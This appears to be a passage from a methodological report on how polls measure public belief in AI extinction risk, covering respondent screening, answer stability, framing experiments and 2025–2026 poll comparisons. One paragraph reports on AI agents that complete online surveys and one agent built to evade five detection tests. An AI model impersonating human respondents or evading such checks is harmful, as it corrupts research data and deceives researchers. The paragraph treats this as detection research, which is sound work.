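Mercer compared three newer methods on 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024. The first used *trap questions* about things that almost certainly weren't true of anyone in the sample, such as using an invented social network called Fizzypress or visiting the International Space Station. The second used an automated service to screen people before the survey by checking their written answers, their devices and their tendency to say yes. The third kept only people whose names and addresses matched a commercial list of voters.

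| | No screening | Trap questions | Automated screening | Voter list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average effect of answer order (points) | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Matching respondents to the voter list left a less honest sample. About half declined to give their names and addresses, and they were more honest on average than those who agreed. Only 3% of those who declined said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed.

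Trap questions look like the best choice for a small survey, since they nearly eliminated indiscriminate yes-saying while removing the fewest people. Both figures for yes-saying make them look slightly better than they are, though, because removing people for saying yes to strange questions naturally reduces the number who say yes.

The last row matters for verbal likelihood questions. If "very likely" is at the top of the list, inattentive people will choose it too often. A pollster can reverse the order for a random half of the sample, which roughly cancels the effect, and use the difference between the halves to judge how much inattention remains.

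Screening out bogus respondents doesn't always make a survey more accurate. Before screening, Mercer's sample had Trump and Kamala Harris tied in the 2024 election, which Trump had just won by about 2 points. Screening with trap questions gave Harris a 3-point lead, and automated screening gave her a 6-point lead. The genuine respondents leaned towards Harris, but bogus respondents who claimed to have voted for Trump had offset this. Two errors in a survey on AI could cancel out in the same way, and nobody would notice because there is no election result to compare the survey with.

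### Honest people with unusual answers

The most tempting check is to delete extreme estimates, and it's also the worst. In the example where 4% of respondents type 100, suppose the sample is 1,000 people and 30 of the 960 honest ones also answer 100. Deleting every 100 removes them along with the 40 bogus respondents. The honest answers added up to 9,600, so what remains is

(9,600 − 3,000) / 930 ≈ 7.1%

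The deletion moves the estimate from 3.6 points above the true 10% to 2.9 points below it. The new estimate is only slightly closer, and its error comes from excluding the people most afraid of AI.

A trap question unrelated to AI does better. If it catches 30 of the 40 bogus respondents and wrongly removes 19 honest ones at random, the mean is

(941 × 10 + 10 × 100) / 951 ≈ 10.9%

Deleting answers of 0% would be just as harmful. Rethink Priorities estimated from its June 2023 poll that 13% of US adults would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly 0%. Some respondents who gave that answer may have been careless, but many presumably do think the idea is absurd.

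Inconsistent answers don't prove carelessness either. Someone who gives the same probability for 10 years and for 50 may have misunderstood the question or think the danger will soon pass. It's safer to decide on the checks before seeing the data, base them on questions that have nothing to do with AI or the end of the world, and publish the results with and without the people who failed them.

### When the respondent is a program

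Opt-in surveys now also attract *AI agents*, programs that can operate a web browser and fill in a questionnaire. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. More than 16% of those people failed some of the tests, which would have made those tests useless for screening. The researchers kept five that worked, including one that checks for unnatural typing and one that hides instructions in text only a program can read.

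Of the people they had watched, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate wasn't significantly higher than the watched group's, but with only 200 respondents, its margin of error is about 3 points.

The political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that could complete a survey undetected. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have exaggerated the danger from such agents. They point out that a fraudster's agent would also have to keep up a believable identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but Zhang and colleagues' later results partly support them. An agent designed with full knowledge of the five tests escaped detection by the four it attempted, but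 it cost $6.23 per survey to run, and the survey paid only $1.

Respondents who consult a chatbot are harder to detect. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that they used AI, but the figure is worrying for surveys that count unprompted mentions of AI, because a respondent who asks a chatbot what might cause human extinction will probably get a list that includes it.

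AI-generated answers would also be harder to spot than a row of 100s. A chatbot asked for the risk of extinction is likely to give a plausible number, such as 5% or 10%. Enough of these answers could move the median, which a few people typing 100 can't do.

### The engineering students

Ovi and colleagues collected the largest set of student p(doom) estimates described here. In September 2024, they emailed every student at the Colorado School of Mines, an engineering university with about 7,600 students. Of the 862 students who gave usable responses, 664 also answered an optional question asking for their p(doom), from 0 ("no chance") to 100 ("certain catastrophe").

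The students' mean estimate was 46.7%, far above the 26% that Rethink Priorities estimated for US adults in June 2023. But the students were estimating "catastrophic outcomes" from AI, with no time limit, and a catastrophe needn't kill everyone. Ovi and colleagues compare the 46.7% with AI researchers' median of 5% for extinction, while acknowledging that they had softened the wording. The two figures are for different events and are different kinds of average.

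They describe their sample as representative of the university with 98% confidence, because it was larger than the 507 people that a standard formula requires. That formula assumes a random draw, and these students chose to reply. Only about 9% of the student body gave an estimate. If the other 91% would have averaged 30%, the true mean for the university would be

0.09 × 46.7 + 0.91 × 30 ≈ 31.5%

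The margin of error on the 46.7% is only about 2 points, so it gives no hint of an error that large.

The students' answers had peaks at about 21% and 61%, which Ovi and colleagues interpret as a polarised student body. They tried to confirm the peaks with a test of *kurtosis*, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. This is limited evidence for two camps, because answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would also differ from a bell curve on that test. Such answers would have a standard deviation of 28.9, close to the students' 28.0. Some of the answers around the middle may also have come from students who had no idea.

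Even a perfect sample of these students couldn't represent the public. They were all studying at one technical university, and 57% of the respondents were men. Weighting can't make the sample representative of US adults, because it includes hardly any retired people or people who never went to university, and weighting can't replace missing groups. Ovi and colleagues warn against generalising even to other engineering students.

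### Comparing countries

Pollsters who compare countries need samples that are biased in similar ways. Dreksler and colleagues note that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in Britain and the United States. Where many people are offline, online panels tend to over-represent young, urban, well-educated people, who may also be the most positive about AI.

Suppose that in two countries, 60% of online adults expect AI to do more good than harm. In the first country, 5% of adults are offline, and in the second, 45% are. Depending on what the offline adults think, the true national figures lie between these limits:

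| | If no offline adults agree | If all offline adults agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5% offline | 57% | 62% |
| 45% offline | 33% | 78% |

The poll shows a tie, but either country could be far more optimistic than the other. Interviewing people in person reduces this problem and also reaches people with no opinion to report, such as the 12% of World Values Survey respondents in Flanders and Nungsari's data who had never heard of AI.

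Translation can itself create differences in survey answers. For example, translating "concerned" as the French *concerné* turns a question about whether AI worries people into one about whether it affects them. Labels such as "somewhat likely" are even harder to translate because English speakers already disagree about what they mean. A common safeguard is *back-translation*, in which a second translator puts the question back into English without seeing the original. This catches outright mistakes but not small differences in tone.

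Language matters within countries too. Rethink Priorities offered its April 2023 survey only in English, while Imagining the Digital Future conducted 27 of its 500 interviews in Spanish. To measure the effect of a translation, a pollster can randomly assign bilingual people to one language or the other. If the two groups' extinction estimates differ by 5 points, the translation may fully explain a 5-point gap between countries surveyed in those languages.

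## Testing whether answers are settled beliefs

A respondent who passes every check for carelessness and types "5%" may still not believe it, because they may have come up with the number in the few seconds since reading the question. A *settled belief* here means one that a person held before the pollster asked, would report again a month later, and relies on in other judgements. In its April 2023 report, Rethink Priorities worried about answers that don't reflect such beliefs, which it called "pseudo-opinions", and said it needed more research to make sure its questions weren't collecting them.

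### Do the numbers obey the rules of probability?

*The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* notes that when an event has no objective probability, researchers can still judge estimates by whether they fit the laws of probability. The chance that AI causes extinction can't exceed the chance of extinction from all causes, and the risk over 10 years can't exceed the risk over 50.

The analyst has to check each person's answers, because medians can look consistent when individuals aren't. These three respondents are invented:

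| Respondent | Extinction caused by AI | Extinction from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Eve | 10% | 5% |
| Femi | 2% | 20% |
| Greta | 1% | 3% |

The medians are 2% and 5%, the same as those the Forecasting Research Institute got from college graduates who answered in percentages. Eve's answers are impossible, even though the medians look sensible together.

If a survey asks about several causes of extinction, their probabilities shouldn't add up to more than the probability of extinction from any cause, since humanity can go extinct only once. A respondent who gives 3% for AI, 3% for nuclear war and 2% for a pandemic, but 5% overall, fails this check. Participants in *Medicine in words and numbers* made the same mistake when they judged the probabilities of competing diagnoses, only one of which could be right. Their answers added up to more than 100% in all three cases, and the excess was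 larger when the list was longer. A pollster who lists ten causes of extinction should therefore expect more failures than one who lists three.

A failure rate is easier to interpret if we know how often people fail on familiar subjects. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, report on an online panel of 1,413 Americans recruited by home address. Panel members estimated their chances of experiencing everyday events, such as visiting the dentist or having a car accident.

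| Inconsistency | Pairs of questions | Average failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a specific event (a dentist visit to fill a cavity) likelier than the general one (any dentist visit) | 4 | 0.40 | 10% |
| Rating an event likelier in the next year than in the next five | 8 | 1.83 | 23% |
| Giving chances that an event will and won't happen that miss 100% by 10 points or more | 4 | 1.27 | 32% |

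Someone typing random numbers would fail the checks in the top two rows about half the time. People know a lot about their own teeth, so their failures don't show that they had no beliefs about going to the dentist. If 23% of respondents gave AI a higher chance of causing extinction in 10 years than in 50, that failure rate would be no worse than normal. A rate near 50% would suggest that the answers mean very little.

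Passing doesn't prove much either, because a respondent who types "5" in every box will always pass the checks in the top two rows. A pollster can catch this person by also asking for the chance that humanity survives, since the answers for extinction and survival should total 100% and this person's would total 10%.

One failure is a poor reason to exclude a respondent. In Sinayev and Peters' data, the four pairs of specific and general events had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.04, so a person who failed on one pair was hardly more likely to fail on another. Excluding people could also bias the result. *Perception of Risk and Terrorism-Related Behavior Change* found that people who did worse on tests of probabilistic reasoning tended to see a higher risk of terrorism. If the same is true of AI, removing everyone with inconsistent answers would leave out part of the public and lower the average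 estimate.

The pollster can instead show people the conflict between their answers ("You gave AI a 10% chance of causing extinction, but gave all causes together 5%") and ask which one they would change. Many answers may still be inconsistent afterwards. In an experiment in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), 30% of respondents revised their forecasts when they had the chance, but only 12.8% of the inconsistent judgements in that group became consistent.

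### Would the same person say 5% again?

The most direct test is to ask the same people again after a delay. Nobody appears to have published such a test for the public's estimates of extinction risk from AI, although it would cost little more than a second survey.

The analyst has to compare individuals here too. Suppose five people answer 1, 5, 5, 10 and 50%, and a month later the same people, in the same order, answer 50, 1, 5, 5 and 10%. The median and mean are unchanged, but only one person has given the same answer twice. A *rank correlation*, which compares the order of respondents and ignores the distances between their answers, would show that individual answers had shifted. It also works when some answers are zero and isn't dominated by the few people who answer 50% or 100%.

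A low correlation could mean that people were guessing both times or that they had changed their minds. A third round can separate these explanations. If *c*₁₂ is the correlation between the answers in rounds 1 and 2, and so on, then

reliability = *c*₁₂ × *c*₂₃ / *c*₁₃

where reliability is the share of the variation in answers that isn't noise. Suppose that *c*₁₂ and *c*₂₃ are both 0.5. If *c*₁₃ is also 0.5, the reliability is 0.5, which means that people have stable views but report them noisily. If *c*₁₃ is 0.25, the reliability is 1, which means that they report their views accurately but the views keep changing. The formula assumes that answers are equally noisy in every round and that people don't remember what they said. A gap of about a month seems reasonable, since people may recall yesterday's answer, and a year is long enough for news about AI to change their minds.

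### The Harvard event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closest to a repeat measurement, but its two survey rounds were only about an hour apart, and respondents heard an argument for the danger of AI in between. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the same anonymous online survey before and after the event.

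| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% band | 60–80% band |
| Mean, using the middle of each band | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Share putting the risk at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Share "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Share agreeing that AI extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

The paper summarises the change as a rise in the median from 50% to 70%, which overstates it. The mean rose by just 6 points. The median was taken from bands, so it could only stay the same or jump to another band. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher band, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same band.

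In the audience, 61% chose the same band both times, but this is only weak evidence of settled beliefs. They could easily remember their answers from an hour earlier, and someone whose estimate moved from 42% to 58% would still be in the same band. The answers about confidence are more informative. Only about one in six began with much confidence in their own estimate, even though they had all chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

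People who had heard more about the arguments before the event were less likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard "a little", 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard "a great deal", 22% raised it and 3% lowered it. Before the event, estimates were not significantly related to how much people had heard. We would expect this pattern if newcomers and veterans can give the same number but only the veterans have thought about it. However, the groups are small, and people rated their familiarity only after the event, when some may have decided, after an hour of new arguments, that they had known little.

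Besides the audience's self-selection, dropout may explain some of the rise. Forty people answered only the survey before the event. If the least persuaded were the most likely to skip the second survey, the rise among people who answered both would be larger than the rise across the whole group. Some respondents may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors.

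The organisers had no comparison group and did not follow up, so nobody knows whether those who moved up still held their new view in April. They could have found out while keeping the answers anonymous by asking people to make up a private code and enter it again in a survey a month later.

### Five headlines about the end of the world

Randomised experiments can show more clearly how easily people's answers change. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once.

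The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines and short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Respondents then rated statements about AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

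The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a scale from 1 to 5. The larger figure is

0.28 / (5 − 1) = 7%

of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. On a second scale in June, from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the distance. That result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and if all of them were false, about three or four would still pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

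Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening, such as bias and misinformation. Their results on this were mixed. In May, the existential headlines seemed to lower the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale, but the effect narrowly missed significance after correction. In June, perceived impact rose by an estimated 0.11 points. The reported p-value suggests a margin of error of about 0.29, so the June experiment makes a fall as large as May's unlikely. People in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this as evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that funders and regulators could still be distracted.

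The small size of the shift suggests that people don't base their answers entirely on whatever is on their minds. If they did, reading five alarming headlines moments earlier should have changed their answers a lot. Respondents in the small polls by AI Impacts also moved only a little after reading an argument about AI risk. But the rating scales had only five or ten points, and people may keep choosing "unlikely" even when their numerical estimates change a lot. The researchers also measured the effect immediately, so the experiments can't show whether it lasted until the next day.

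### Letting people say that they don't know

Rethink Priorities estimated from its April 2023 poll that 4% of US adults would answer "don't know" about a pause on some AI research and 9% about federal regulation of AI. Shares this low may mean that most people have opinions on these subjects, or that choosing "support" takes no more effort than choosing "don't know".

Giving the option to a random half of the sample shows what people without a view do when they have to answer. Suppose 25% of that half choose "don't know" and the other 75% give a mean extinction estimate of 12%. In the half without the option, the mean is 20%. If the option doesn't change anyone else's answer, the people who would have chosen it must have averaged

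(20 − 0.75 × 12) / 0.25 = 44%

An average that close to 50% would suggest that many of them typed 50% to mean "no idea". People without a view would then account for 11 of the 20 percentage points in the ordinary poll's mean.

"Don't know" can also mean "I don't know the exact figure". A respondent may be sure that the risk is between 1% and 30% but feel unable to pick a number. The pollster can ask people who answer "don't know" whether they think the risk is more or less than 1%, and then whether it is more or less than 10%. Anyone who still can't say probably has no estimate.

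### Asking how people got their number

Interviews with 20 or 30 respondents can show how settled their answers are, which a thousand typed answers can't. An interviewer might ask someone who answered 5% how they arrived at that number, what they pictured happening, and whether 1% or 20% would have felt wrong. Someone who accepts anything from 0.1% to 40% has a vague impression that extinction is possible, while someone who rejects both 1% and 20% has something closer to an estimate. The range of answers a person accepts also shows how much of a later change in their answer would be within their own uncertainty.

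The main weakness of interviews is that people may invent reasons for their answers to avoid looking foolish. A respondent who guessed 5% can easily come up with an argument for it a minute later. The interviewer can reduce this problem by asking people to think aloud as they answer, before they have a number to defend, and by making it clear that "I just guessed" is an acceptable explanation.

### Does the estimate fit the person's priorities?

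The remaining test is whether people's other choices make sense given their estimates. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report five relevant studies in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. All five covered extinction from any cause. AI appeared at most as one example in a list with nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics, so none of the figures below estimates the risk of extinction from AI. The American respondents came from Prolific and the Chinese respondents from Lucid, both online sampling platforms.

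| Where and when | Respondents | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US, July 2022 | 185 | Estimates, and how likely extinction must be to become the top priority |
| China, February 2023 | 143 | The same, in Mandarin |
| US, March 2024 | 251 | Ranking extinction against seven other issues |
| US, January 2023 | 1,000 | Experiment: asking first about the death of a city |
| US, March 2023 | 568 | Experiment: training in expected-value reasoning |

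Most respondents thought extinction would be bad (66% to 70% in the three surveys that included the question), and 92% of those in the July 2022 survey believed humanity could do something to reduce the risk. The researchers then asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became "the very highest priority of governments and society". They call this the *required likelihood*.

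| | US, July 2022 | China, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of extinction | 5% | 15% |
| Mean estimate | 20.1% | 22.5% |
| Median required likelihood | 30% | 40% |
| Share whose required likelihood was above their own estimate | 71% | 64% |

The March 2024 survey also found a US median of 5%. The difference between the American and Chinese estimates wasn't statistically significant, and the time horizons differed slightly ("the next 100 years" in the US and "this century" in China). The Chinese sample excluded 59 of 202 recruits for failing an attention check, compared with 13 of 198 in the US.

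These figures seem to fit together, because people who think extinction fairly unlikely don't want it to come before everything else. But 62.7% of the same American respondents had agreed that reducing the risk of extinction *should* be the very highest priority. Since 71.4% had given numbers implying that it shouldn't be, at least

62.7 + 71.4 − 100 ≈ 34%

of them contradicted themselves. Some probably agreed with the statement because it sounded worthy and nothing else was competing with it.

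Asking people to rank extinction against other issues made a large difference. When the March 2024 respondents ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) had seemed to show the opposite. The researchers asked 183 Americans whether funding work against extinction was more or less important than funding other areas of government, such as education and health care. The average answer was 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers favored work against extinction.

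Respondents in July 2022 also thought the world should spend far more on preventing extinction. The median answer was 11% of global income, compared with the 2% they believed it already spent. Two per cent of global income is around $2 trillion a year, so people may type "2%" to mean "not much" when estimating spending, as they seem to when estimating risk.

### First a city, then the world

In the January 2023 experiment, Coleman and colleagues tried to lower the likelihood at which respondents would make an extinction risk the top priority, and to see whether their priorities changed as a result. They asked a random half of the respondents to imagine a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people, and to say how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. Everyone then answered the same question about a risk that would kill all of humanity.

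Thinking about the city first cut the median required likelihood for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Someone who has just demanded a 20% risk before putting the city first can see that the whole world deserves a lower bar. If only the number of deaths mattered, the bar should be about 8,000 times lower:

20% / 8,000 = 0.0025%

so 9.5% is still very high by that standard.

Respondents then rated whether they would rather put limited resources into reducing extinction risk or into each of five current issues, from −3 (strongly prefer the current issue) to +3 (strongly prefer reducing extinction risk). The average was 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 in the group that had considered the city, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers see this as a sign that people don't set priorities by comparing how likely extinction is with how likely it would have to be to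 be a priority.

The experiment may have been too small to show that. The city question reduced the share of people whose required likelihood exceeded their estimate from 75.1% to 62.7%, so it took only about 12% of the sample past their own threshold. If every one of them had then moved a full point towards extinction prevention, the average would have risen by just

0.124 × 1 ≈ 0.12

which is close to the 0.10 that the researchers observed. The margin of error on the difference was about 0.18. The result is therefore compatible both with no effect and with people following their thresholds quite faithfully.

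### Training in expected value

The March 2023 experiment tested whether people would give extinction more priority if they knew how to weigh small chances of huge losses. A random half of the respondents spent 10 to 15 minutes learning about *expected value*, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it is. In one example, a volcano was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands of people if nobody prepared, so preparing was worthwhile. This group then did three practice problems with feedback, and 85% got at least two right. The researchers told them to apply the method to the remaining questions.

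| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of extinction this century | 12% | 5% |
| Median required likelihood | 22% | 20% |
| Average priority (−3 to +3) | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| Share whose required likelihood was above their estimate | 61% | 77% |

The training failed to raise the priority of extinction or to lower the required likelihood. Its only clear effect was to cut the estimates by more than half, which the researchers hadn't predicted. Practising with unlikely events may make people more willing to use small numbers, as may have happened when the Forecasting Research Institute showed the graduates examples of rare events. The control group did no exercise, so the effect could also come from spending 15 minutes working carefully with any numbers. Giving that group ordinary percentage problems would have tested this.

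Coleman and colleagues suggest three reasons why priorities didn't change: people couldn't transfer the method to extinction, they already reasoned roughly this way, or their priorities are "relatively fixed". The researchers' own data cast doubt on the last explanation. The untrained group averaged −0.68, whereas the control group in the city experiment two months earlier had averaged +0.54 on what the article describes as the same scale. Chance can't explain a gap of 1.2 points between samples of this size. The people in the city experiment had just imagined a risk that would kill everyone on Earth, which may have led them to give extinction a higher priority. Reversing the scale by mistake in one of the analyses would also produce a gap like this. Unless the gap comes from such a mistake, priorities can change a good deal with context.

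### A mismatch doesn't prove disbelief

People may fail to act on a probability even when they accept it. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) told respondents the probabilities so that there would be no doubt about what they believed. In the first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three threats to humanity. For each threat, they saw the chance of disaster and how much the money could reduce it.

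The best strategy is often surprising, because humanity has to survive every threat. Suppose it has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%:

0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6%

0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%

Respondents spread their money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. In the model that Elga and colleagues fitted to the choices, respondents gave the chance of survival about a quarter of the weight that the best strategy would (0.97 against 3.63), and the effectiveness of spending about four-fifths (2.39 against 2.98). So if someone gives extinction a 5% chance and then ranks it below homelessness, the ranking alone can't show that the 5% was insincere.

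People who give the same estimate of extinction risk can also give it different priority because of their moral views. Schubert and colleagues asked Britons to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Among those who ranked the three in that order, only 23% thought going from 80% to 100% was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80%. Most people, then, don't regard extinction as uniquely terrible, so they have less reason to put a small chance of it ahead of everything else. The share rose to 50% among people who had first read a short text about humanity's long-term future, which suggests that many hadn't considered that future until prompted.

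### Invented on the spot, or real but vague?

High public estimates of AI extinction risk have two competing interpretations. One is that people mostly come up with a number when a pollster asks for it, so the poll measures little beyond the effect of its own wording. The other is that the number reflects a real but imprecise worry, which people rank below more immediate concerns.

Supporters of the on-the-spot interpretation can point to how easily the estimates change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, asking for odds and adding examples cut the median estimate of extinction risk from AI 600,000-fold. Fifteen minutes of training more than halved the estimates for extinction in general. No one who firmly believed in 5% would change their estimate this much. The steady US median of 5% is weak evidence against this interpretation, because people who habitually type "5" for "unlikely"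 would produce the same median without sharing a belief about extinction.

But this interpretation doesn't explain why people's broader views are so much steadier than their numerical estimates. Five frightening headlines moved ratings of AI by only a few per cent of the scale, and in every survey by Coleman and colleagues that included the question, at least two-thirds of respondents said extinction would be bad.

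The low priority people give extinction is easier to explain if their answers reflect real but vague beliefs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages and chose which would be most likely and which least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers work in advocacy and favour campaigning on everyday harms, so they had a stake in the result. The method also ranks themes against each other, so one would finish last even if people cared about all six.

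Competition from other concerns can explain almost any low ranking, so this interpretation needs to make a prediction that could turn out false. For instance, if priority ratings depended on the estimate, they should have fallen when training cut the median estimate from 12% to 5%. They stayed about the same, with a margin of error of about 0.23 points on the seven-point scale. The worry may well be real, but the estimate doesn't seem to drive people's priorities.

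The evidence so far best fits a mixture of settled beliefs and answers made up on the spot. Many people seem to have a lasting impression that extinction is unlikely but possible, and turn it into a number only when someone asks. A pollster could test this by asking the same 1,000 people to estimate the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage, and a month later as "1 in X". The median would probably be much lower in the second round. But if the numbers reflect a real worry, the people who gave the highest estimates in the first round should also tend to give the highest in the second, and the rank correlation between the rounds might be 0.5 or more. If people invent their answers, it should be close to zero.

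## Comparing polls and tracking change

Between October 2025 and September 2026, pollsters published figures of 53%, 27%, 63% and 73% for the share of Americans who saw AI as a danger to humanity's survival. Each figure comes from a different question, so the changes in question could have produced the 20-point rise from the first figure to the last without anyone changing their mind.

### The polls side by side

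The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the dates, sample and answers for a poll that Public First ran for the news outlet Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports another poll from the same week. In the table, questions in quotation marks are in the pollster's own words, and the others are paraphrases.

| Pollster and date | Question | Sample | Result |
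|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 1,770 US adults | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov in Britain, December 2025 | How concerned people are that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity | 1,287 UK adults | 75% concerned (29% very, 45% somewhat) |
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 3,008 US registered voters | 27% likely |
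| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 2,064 US adults | 63% at least moderate (17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate) |
| CBS News, published 18 September 2026 | Whether people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | US adults | Most worry |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | US adults | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |
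| YouGov in the US, September 2026 | How concerned people are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | US adults | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

YouGov used different wording again in Britain on 10 September 2026, asking whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who puts the risk at 2% could reasonably call it realistic, so the answers aren't comparable with answers about whether extinction is likely.

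The samples also differ, because Quinnipiac calls random phone numbers while YouGov and Public First ran their polls online. The Politico poll's published margin of error, 2.2 points, is exactly what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 2,064 people, so it seems not to include an adjustment for weighting. With a design effect of 1.8, the margin would be about 2.9 points, which is still far too small to explain gaps of 10 to 46 points between polls.

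### How much of the spread could come from wording?

All of it could. This invented population gives the same four results as the American polls, although nobody in it changes their mind:

| Share of adults | What they believe | The Argument | Yahoo | Politico | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | AI will probably kill everyone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 26% | AI will probably ruin civilisation, but some people will survive | no | yes | yes | yes |
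| 10% | Disaster is unlikely, but the risk is moderate | no | no | yes | yes |
| 10% | The risk is small but worrying | no | no | no | yes |
| 27% | The risk isn't worth worrying about | no | no | no | no |
| Total "yes" | | 27% | 53% | 63% | 73% |

The real public won't divide this neatly, and the table shows only that wording alone could be the explanation. To judge how much wording matters, we can compare polls that used similar wording at different times. In the summer of 2023, 76% of voters in an AI Policy Institute poll thought AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. In December 2025, 75% of Britons told YouGov they were concerned about much the same thing, and Quinnipiac's 73% followed in September 2026. The three results are within three points of each other, even though the polls covered three years and two countries.

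Polls that used different wording in the same year differed much more. When YouGov asked Americans in April 2023 about AI *causing* the end of the human race, 46% were concerned, 30 points below the AI Policy Institute's figure a few months later. The institute polled voters and asked about belief rather than concern, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But the institute's phrase "could eventually pose a threat" probably explains much of it, because people can agree with it while thinking the threat remote.

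Results also depend on which answers a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. Later that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options on the pace of development. 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. Some people who prefer a pause to continuing probably prefer slowing down to either. Campaigners for and against a pause could therefore each cite an accurate figure that suits them.

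Comparing polls is still useful for finding results that don't depend on the wording. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys on general attitudes to AI, leaving out every opt-in poll. In all five, more people were negative than positive. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle answer. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll found that 55% expected more harm than good and 34% more good than harm. The ratio of negative to positive answers was almost six to one in Pew's survey but about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's, so the direction of opinion is a much safer finding than the ratio.

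### Why "concerned" doesn't mean "expects"

The share of people concerned about a cause of extinction can differ widely from the share who think it likely. In YouGov's follow-up poll of April 2023, 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity and 44% thought it likely. But 62% thought an act of God was likely to end humanity, and only 42% were concerned about it. Perhaps some believers don't regard God's plans as something to worry about.

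Quinnipiac's question makes it especially easy to express concern without expecting extinction. "Could" and "potentially" both allow for remote possibilities, and a threat to human survival needn't end in extinction. The question also doesn't specify who would be responsible for the threat. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments with AI weapons.

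Reporters often replaced the pollsters' words with stronger ones. International Business Times reported Quinnipiac's result as *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Common Dreams reported the Politico result as *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), although the answers described the size of a risk, not a feeling. Landymore (2026) used an even stronger word in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, a headline that describes even respondents who calmly judged the risk to be moderate as terrified.

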